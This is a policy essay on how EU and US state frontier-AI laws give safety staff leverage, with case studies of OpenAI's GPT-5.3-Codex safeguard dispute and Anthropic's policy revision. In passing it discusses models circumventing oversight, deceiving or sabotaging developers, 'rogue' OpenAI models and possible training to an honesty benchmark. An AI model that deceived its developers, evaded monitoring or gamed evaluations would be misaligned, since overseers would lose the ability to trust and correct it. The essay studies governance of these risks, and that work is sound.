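# How Legal Obligations Give Safety Staff Leverage Inside AI Companies

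## The laws, the staff and the idea of legal leverage

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Their safety staff assess or reduce severe risks from those models, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. For years these employees worked under rules that their companies wrote and could change. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that, taken together, require developers to describe how they manage severe risks, assess their models, report serious incidents and (everywhere but New York) not retaliate against staff who raise concerns. State legislators presented their laws mainly as transparency measures, but a law that requires a company to do safety work may also strengthen the people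 who do it. The question is whether these laws have that effect, especially in companies whose leaders care little about catastrophe.

Safety staff usually advise the people who make decisions. Suppose a team finds that a new model needs three more weeks of testing. The person who owns the release date can agree, offer one week, or point out that a competitor is about to release its own model. If the request would take time or money and has no backing from outside the team, that person can refuse it with little consequence.

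In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, describes a bad version of this situation. A company in a great rush employs ten people who are seriously worried about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended. The company pays lip service to AI risk in general but does not take misalignment very seriously. The ten have some freedom because the company, like many startups, lets people build what they choose. But they have little political capital, and all they can do is make it easier for the company to put up with them than to fire them. Whatever they build must therefore use few resources (Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power) and ask almost nothing of other teams, because colleagues will undo any measure that makes their own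 work harder. He still thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially.

Several readers found even this too optimistic. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that approximately zero useful measures leave everyone else's workflow unchanged. He also doubted the 3% figure and guessed 0.3% instead. He reasoned that ten people among a thousand researchers might start with 1% of the computing power, then lose some of it because the company values their work less than other research. He added that a team can do useful safety work even with that little. All of these numbers are guesses. The dispute about workflow matters more, because if Shah is right, nearly everything worth doing needs the cooperation of people the ten cannot command.

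Shlegeris's essay leaves out legal duties, which change the position of the ten a little. *California SB 53* (2025), the statute as archived online by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company. This is very close to what the ten worry about, and the company now has to address it in writing whatever its leaders think of it. If the framework promises monitoring of internal models, a manager who switches the monitoring off because it annoys the engineers may put the company in breach of the law.

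### Leverage, standing and capacity

Leverage is the ability to change a company decision that would otherwise have gone the other way. This is a demanding test. A team that asks for two weeks of testing and gets them from an executive who would have agreed anyway has shown no leverage. If the executive wanted to ship on Tuesday, and waits two weeks because a lawyer has explained that the company owes the public a risk assessment, then the law has supplied some. (The test also makes leverage hard to see from outside. An outsider can observe what a company did and has to guess what it would have done.)

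Formal standing is a recognised role, right or duty that obliges others to consult, inform or obey someone in a decision. A safety lead whose signature every release needs has formal standing. Formal standing doesn't guarantee leverage, because a company can consult its safety lead on every launch and overrule her each time. An engineer with no title may still have leverage if the chief executive listens to them. Safety capacity is the people, tools, access, time and authority with which a company can find and reduce a risk. It belongs to the company as a whole, and a company can have a good deal of it, such as skilled testers with plenty of computing power, while giving those testers no influence over what happens to their results.

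These laws mostly impose duties on companies rather than give powers to employees. Most of the operative sentences in SB 53 take the form "a large frontier developer shall". The provision closest to a release decision requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards as part of deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must therefore include some review in the decision, but it chooses who carries out the review and whether a reviewer's "no" is binding.

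Employees' own rights are narrower. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report dangers and violations to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, use an anonymous internal channel, and sue over retaliation. None of these rights lets a researcher demand computing power, inspect a training run or delay a launch. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, gives covered employees similar protections. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, notes that New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections.

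The European rules go somewhat further on resources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes in its summary of the four regimes that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money, computing power and information. Even so, the company makes this commitment, and a regulator supervises it. If safety staff gain leverage from any of these laws, it will therefore be mostly indirect, because they are the people who can do what the law requires of the company, or who know whether anyone has done it.

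### Four regimes

The three state laws share most of their definitions, nearly word for word. The main duties in each apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each law concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of a few listed ways, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

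The EU rules address "systemic risk", their term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Their computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the EU regulator may exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law.

| Regime | Who is covered | Risks in scope | When duties begin | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
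|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions above and below the line | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
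| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
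| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency administers the act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows far larger fines than the American laws do. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. New York and Illinois add a penalty of $1,000 for each day a large developer operates without a disclosure statement on file, which is a negligible sum for a company of that size.

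New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act within months of passing it. The New York State Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article. The amending text printed by the New York State Assembly (2026) also lets the new office make further rules, so the duties there may grow. In Illinois, the state disclosure statement and the employee protections start in 2027, and the framework and audits a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The statute sets no later date for incident reports, so those duties seem to start in 2027 too.

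The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's legally binding requirements for general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among that chapter's signatories. Meta declined to sign but is still bound by the Act. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, a company in Meta's position must make its own case that it evaluates its models, assesses and reduces systemic risks, tracks and reports serious incidents, and keeps its models secure.

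The difference could be considerable for safety staff. According to METR's summary, the specific requirements on internal governance and the requirement to have a safety framework both come from the Code. An employee of a signatory who wants more computing power for evaluations can point to a measure that mentions computing resources. An employee of a non-signatory has to argue that the company cannot adequately perform its general duty to assess and mitigate risk with what the team has now. That argument may be good, but it gives a reluctant manager more room to disagree.

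### From a duty to a consequence

A legal duty helps a safety team only if several steps succeed in sequence. One example is SB 53's transparency report, which a company must publish before or when it releases a new frontier model.

1. The duty creates a task. A large developer has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of their results, so somebody has to carry out assessments.
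2. The task needs skills and access that safety staff have. Finding out whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen takes people who know how to test for it and who can get at the model before release.
3. The work leaves a record, such as test results, drafts, a published summary and perhaps an email asking for more time.
4. Someone outside the company can check the record.
5. A breach has a cost that the company would rather avoid.

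The later steps, such as a call from the Attorney General, affect decisions long before anyone reaches them. A manager deciding whether to grant two more weeks of testing acts on her guess about whether an outsider will ever look, and how much it would hurt the company if one did. If she thinks nobody will look, she has little reason to give the task to her best people or to tolerate an awkward record.

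The statutes leave room for leverage to fail at each step. Developers write their own frameworks, and SB 53 lists ten subjects on which they must describe their approach but sets no minimum standard for the tests, so a company that promises little creates few tasks for itself. A company does not have to issue a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The duties could also disappear. CSIS reports that the Trump administration wants a federal framework that displaces state AI laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

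The state laws rarely name who inside the company must do the work, so it doesn't automatically go to safety staff. A legal department or a consultancy can draft most of a framework and may ask the safety team for only a small part of it.

The record can also be incomplete. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A cautious lawyer might also advise the safety team to raise concerns by phone, which could leave no written record.

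Checks on compliance are also weak in places. California requires no independent audit, and it exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, but METR reads this as a check on whether the company did what its framework and the statute require, not on whether its models are safe. The American fines are small, and in all three states only the Attorney General can sue for them. A safety researcher who is certain that her company has broken its own framework can report the breach but cannot sue for the penalty herself.

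### A reason managers must heed, or more paperwork

On the hopeful view, a legal duty gives a weak safety team a reason that counts with managers who don't share its fears. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario may have good evidence, but they lack such a reason. An executive who is indifferent to misalignment may still listen to the company's general counsel, and the discussion can move from whether a disaster is likely, which nobody in the room can settle, to whether the company has kept its published commitments. On this view, the laws should matter most in careless companies, because a company that already runs thorough assessments changes little when the law requires them. The Californian legislature saw a similar gap, finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

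Some support for this view comes from duties that were dropped before the bills became law, which suggests that someone expected them to be burdensome. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. A similar requirement was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final version.

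A sceptic can draw on the same history. CSIS finds that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. If so, the laws largely require what the better companies already did, plus written proof, and people who would otherwise be testing models spend hours producing it. A team of ten must handle a framework with a yearly review, a report for every new or substantially modified model, regular risk summaries for up to three states, incident reports with different deadlines, a confidential model report for the EU's AI Office before a signatory puts a model on the European market, and eventually questions from an Illinois auditor. If two of the ten do only this, the team has a fifth fewer people for other work. The company may end up with symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and documents that show obedience to a law without changing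 what the organisation does.

Governor Kathy Hochul also raised concerns about compliance work when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail about what they required, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought New York's law closer to California's, which should spare companies some duplicate work. A clause in all three state laws should also reduce duplication by letting developers put the required information in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

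Both views can be right about different duties. A safety team loses nothing when a law requires a dangerous-capability test that the team already wanted to run, but reformatting last month's results for a third state agency makes no model safer. Much therefore depends on whether a company can meet a duty with documents it already has, which is the option a careless company will look for first. If it can, the duty mostly takes up the safety team's time. If the duty requires a fresh result about a new model, someone has to provide model access, computing power and time in the schedule, which gives the safety team an opening to ask for them.

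## Published safety frameworks that bind the company

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy faced no penalty and owed the public an explanation at most. The major US companies had promised world leaders at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies. SB 53 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, under rules set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer that breaks a promise it has published violates the law even if nobody is harmed, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

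A safety researcher can only tell her manager that skipping a test is unlawful if the published framework requires that test. Her leverage therefore depends heavily on the meeting where the framework was drafted months earlier, and on whether anyone from the safety team attended.

### What the framework has to cover

SB 53 requires the framework to address ten subjects. The company must describe how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), critical safety incidents, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Finally, it must explain how the company incorporates published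 standards and industry best practice, when it updates the framework, and what internal governance ensures that people follow it.

A company's stated approach to any of these subjects can commit it to very little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the Code of Practice, covers outside assessors by stating that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The word "may" gives little leverage to a safety team that wants an outside laboratory to test a model. If OpenAI had written "will, before each major release", the team could have asked for a contract, a budget and a date.

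New York's RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks than California does, according to METR. The Code of Practice is more specific on two matters, requiring a signatory's framework to explain how the company decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable and how it divides responsibility for assessing and reducing risk among its staff. The signatory gives this document to the AI Office, but has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR also notes that the Code encourages signatories to explain the framework to their staff but does not require it. That could be a weakness, because researchers who haven't read the framework can't invoke its commitments.

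### Who gets to say that a model is safe

The framework sets out what the company intends to do, and the transparency report covers what it did for a particular model. When releasing a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer, large or small, must publish the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact it. A large developer must also report summaries of its risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

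The company has some control over when this duty applies, because it sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. In February 2026, for example, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations for any update that materially increased performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson answered that the mode ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

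SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable. If an executive declines to read a model's test results and then says the model is harmless, the exception may not apply, even if the executive is sincere.

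Safety staff can influence what the company publishes because they usually know whether it is true. Suppose someone writes in a draft report that "extensive testing" found no significant cyber risk. The evaluator who ran the tests tells the company's lawyer in writing that they took two days and that her team never gave the model the tools a real attacker would use. The company would now struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, so the lawyer has a reason to side with her against the writer.

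But the lawyer can fix the problem either by getting the evaluator another week of testing or by changing "extensive" to "initial". Changing the word is much easier, and most companies would probably do that. The evaluator has then made the public record more accurate without affecting the release. She has more leverage when the accurate sentence would embarrass the company. A large developer can't leave the subject out, because it has to summarise its assessments and their results, and few executives would want to publish that the company skipped a safeguard its own framework names. Doing the work may then be easier.

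### One clause from draft to breach

The wording of a promise determines what anyone can ask for under it. The table compares three versions. The middle one is close to the release rule in OpenAI's 2026 framework, and the other two are invented.

| Clause | What a staff member can demand before launch | Cheapest way to comply | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will test for cyber capability" | Some test | A quick run of an old benchmark | The absence of any test |
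| "We will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels" | A judgement on whether the risk is acceptable | A generous judgement | Records in which the company itself called the risk unacceptable |
| "No release until named safeguards are verified" | The safeguards, a check that they work, and time for both | A finding that the model is too weak to need them | A release date earlier than the verification |

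Suppose a company's safety lead proposes a strict clause for models that reach the framework's high cyber threshold. The company could not release such a model until the safety team had verified that the misuse monitor catches 95% of test attacks. The company's lawyer asks what happens at 94%, and the head of product would prefer "appropriate safeguards". They settle on a sentence that names the monitor and requires verification but omits the figure, and the company publishes it.

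Six months later, a new model reaches the threshold. Nobody has tested the monitor on it, the test takes two weeks, and the launch is on Tuesday. Because of the sentence the company published, the safety lead can point out that launching on Tuesday would break the framework. The testing clause in the table's first row would have left her nothing to ask for, because the cyber tests are finished. The chief executive can delay the launch, offer the model only to a few trusted customers (if the framework doesn't count that as a release), argue that the model falls below the threshold, change the framework, or launch anyway.

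If he launches anyway, the company is in breach that day. The transparency report adds to his problem, because it must summarise the steps the company took to follow its framework. The company must either admit there that nobody verified the monitor, which publishes evidence of the breach, or imply that somebody did and risk a second violation for a misleading statement.

Precise promises are easier for outsiders to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and anyone could compare that score with the limit. Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The company may have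 made the model more honest to meet the threshold, or it may have trained to the test.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over such a clause began within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity under its own safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

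OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards for that level. Two entries cover security controls and misuse by outsiders. The disputed entry covers the risk that the model itself might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. It reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment".

On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of launching the model without these misalignment safeguards, and therefore of breaking both its framework and SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It had already explained in the system card that it meant the framework to require these safeguards only when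 high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The column next to the list of safeguards describes the risk that each capability creates, and it mentions models bypassing OpenAI's controls in conjunction with long-range autonomy. If the safeguards exist to meet that risk, a model without that autonomy arguably doesn't need them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, also left room for this reading by saying that high cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

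On balance, the text supports the critics. The entry contains no condition about autonomy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as the first suggested claim for a case that a misaligned model can't do severe harm. OpenAI could have made that claim in its formal report on safeguards and had it assessed by the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body of company leaders that oversees the framework. Instead, it treated the lack of autonomy as a reason for not needing the safeguards.

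The evidence on autonomy was mixed as well. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, but it also wrote there that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing body saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage cyber operations, and OpenAI had seen no evidence that it was inclined to sabotage or escape. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

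Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which has to adopt a plan of its own choice and then be honest about it. When Nolan asked, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher mentions no ruling or fine in her later account for the Midas Project, and she points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

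An official who took up the case would first have to determine which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. This is unclear, because OpenAI did not publish the document it now calls its SB 53 framework until 28 May. If the Preparedness Framework had that status, any ambiguity in it would give OpenAI only limited protection, because the good-faith exception covers statements but not the separate duty to comply. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore still have broken it. If the Preparedness Framework did not have that status, the bar on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

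OpenAI's defence also relied on its safety staff. Its spokesperson told Nolan that "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group" had confirmed the finding on autonomy. When a company needs its experts' judgement to answer an accusation of lawbreaking, the experts have leverage because they can withhold it. How much leverage they have depends on their independence, and under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI has not said whether anyone in the group asked for the missing safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had gone rogue, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026).

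### How a company changes its promise

A company can also remove a clause it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the statute doesn't define what counts as a good reason, so a company can lawfully weaken its framework if its justification is honest.

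The 30-day deadline for publishing changes leaves it unclear which version of the framework applies in the meantime. Suppose an executive drops a clause on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new text four weeks later. The company might argue that it met the deadline. The Attorney General might answer that the company had to comply with its published framework, which still contained the clause on Tuesday. The wording leaves room for both arguments, so a careful lawyer would probably insist on publishing first. Publishing first gives the safety team a little leverage, because the company then has to weaken its promise in public and explain why just before a launch.

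The reasons the company gives must also be true, because its justification is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It can write that competitors have moved ahead, but it cannot claim that experience has shown the clause to be unnecessary if the people who ran the tests concluded the opposite.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of a company withdrawing a promise. The policy had committed Anthropic to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development when the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

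Gallagher reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

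Critics saw the change as a failure that others had predicted. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher expects other developers to follow Anthropic's lead. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse the change and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also credits the company with a comparatively detailed framework and with commitments to third-party audits.

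Karnofsky's explanation deserves to be taken seriously by anyone who wants strict clauses, because the pressure he describes falls on safety staff. If a finding of "High" stops a launch, everyone with an interest in the launch has an interest in the finding, and the people who produce it are the evaluators. A strict clause gives them power over the release only if they can report a result without somebody leaning on them. A different trigger might ease this. OpenAI applied its high cyber safeguards because it could not rule the capability out, and a framework that made this a firm rule would leave less to argue about. (The GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests that the argument may just move to the next condition.)

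### Does the law reward vague promises?

The pause pledge was probably never legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it endorsed SB 53 partly because the law gives developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. If SB 53 made only the compliance framework binding, Anthropic could drop the pause without breaking the law or having to justify the change to the state.

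OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document keeps the old description of high cyber capability almost word for word and calls it Tier 2. But it lists no safeguards for that tier, so it has no counterpart to the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Instead, it contains a general promise of "appropriate" measures that bring risk down to "acceptable" levels. It covers internal-use risks only "in some cases".

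The main objection to binding frameworks is that they punish companies that promise a lot. A commitment to "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, so a developer takes on more risk by committing to a named safeguard. Two leading companies have now put general language in the document written for the law and their detailed commitments in another, which is good evidence for this objection. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

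The policy writer Dean Ball has defended this flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices, so technologists should take the lead. He may be right about legislators, but his argument supports letting companies revise specific promises as they learn more, not letting them avoid making any. California's lawmakers did not expect transparency to be enough. They wrote in the findings attached to SB 53 that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks.

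The objection is weaker in two respects. First, the law still partly constrains how a company treats a detailed policy outside the legal framework. If the company tells the public that it follows the policy and knows that it doesn't, it has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, though it remains free to abandon the policy openly. Second, voluntary text may still influence decisions. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for deployment, and mentioned the Critical threshold among the developments behind it. The pause was narrower than the halt in the policy, and the company also cited rapid progress in its research, so it is hard to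 judge how much the clause influenced the decision.

Second, even general language can give a safety team something to use. OpenAI's new framework is vague about what level of risk is acceptable, but it commits the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A researcher who doubts that a model is ready can ask to see the justification before launch, and ask who wrote it. If no one has written it, launching the model would break a binding commitment. Otherwise, she can point out any of those conditions that already apply.

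SB 53 also requires each framework to cover how the company revises it, so a company can bind itself to a procedure for changing its promises. Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness may propose updates, as may the General Counsel, other senior officers and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required, and material changes go to a board committee for oversight. The procedure therefore lets safety leaders formally propose stronger clauses but not block weaker ones. A rule that no one may weaken a safeguard without the written opinion of the Head of Preparedness would be easy to add. The company could later delete the rule, but it would have to publish and explain the deletion.

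## Duties to name responsible people and give them resources

The state laws let each company decide whether to have a Head of Preparedness. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more prescriptive. In Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to make clear who is responsible for what in managing systemic risk, to give those people appropriate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Of all the provisions in the four regimes, this commitment comes closest to giving safety staff formal standing.

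According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have also made these promises by signing the code, in addition to the four signatories that METR names.

### Four jobs in Commitment 8

| Job | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watching over the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
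| Ownership | Managing the risks from the company's models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk process, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

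The right-hand column describes a safe harbour. Under the Code, a signatory that adopts the whole arrangement is presumed to have met the duty to define responsibilities. A company may organise itself differently, but it then does not get that presumption and has to show that its responsibilities are clear.

Safety staff mostly do support and monitoring. If a company's most senior safety employee reports to the head of research, who also sets the training schedule, and no other executive is in charge of monitoring, the company doesn't meet the conditions of the safe harbour. The safety team can then cite the Code when it asks for an executive of its own. The AI Office could also notice the gap, because the company has to describe its division of responsibility in the framework it submits.

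The executives whose work creates a risk own it. This partly favours the product side, since the owner will often make the decision and the Code doesn't oblige them to follow the monitor's advice. But it also stops a head of product from treating a dangerous capability as someone else's responsibility, because when an evaluator finds one, the company has already named the executive who must deal with it.

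A company can give a safety officer a part in go/no-go decisions, which is more formal standing than the Code gives anyone. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). But this standing comes from company policy, which the company can change.

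The Code requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, computing power and access to information. Its glossary says the items in such lists are a minimum, so a company can't hire ten researchers and leave them without computing power. Because the duty falls on the top of the company, a safety lead whose request is turned down by a middle manager can ask whether the executives or the board have reviewed the allocation, as they should have.

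The duty to promote a healthy risk culture is softer, because the Code offers only examples of such a culture. In these examples, leaders explain the framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about systemic risk, anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on internal reports and doesn't retaliate against staff who go to the authorities. The most useful example for evaluators is that staff should have incentives and enough independence to "encourage an unbiased assessment" of the models' risks. An evaluator whose bonus depends on the launch date could cite that phrase when asking for a different bonus. The example also addresses the pressure on test findings that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

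### What evaluators should get before a release

Appendix 3 of the Code is much more specific, but it covers only the teams that evaluate models. These teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. A legal department would struggle to meet that standard, so in practice the testing has to be done by people with the skills of safety staff, though a company could still hire contractors who have them.

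The team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, raw output scores, and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because when safeguards block answers about pathogens, evaluators learn little about what an attacker might extract by getting around them. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out a model's abilities.

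Evaluators must also receive information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. They must have enough computing budget for long, parallel and repeated runs. They also need adequate staff and enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that can make a model look weaker than it is.

Time is the only one of these resources for which the Code gives a number. It describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. METR reads the figure as a recommendation for access before release. This fits the rest of the Code, which requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. On that reading, evaluators should have the model at least four weeks before launch.

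A determined manager can find ways around the 20-day figure. The Code presents it as an example, so he can argue that a familiar test needs less time. A company doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and quick automated tests during training are exempt from Appendix 3. The appendix also doesn't specify how finished the model must be when the 20 days begin, so a team could work mostly on an early version and receive the final one on the last day.

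### Independent evaluators from outside

A signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them access, information, time and resources that are adequate by the same standards. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management, and the company must not control their conclusions. The Code doesn't ban paying evaluators, but a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer might not count as independent.

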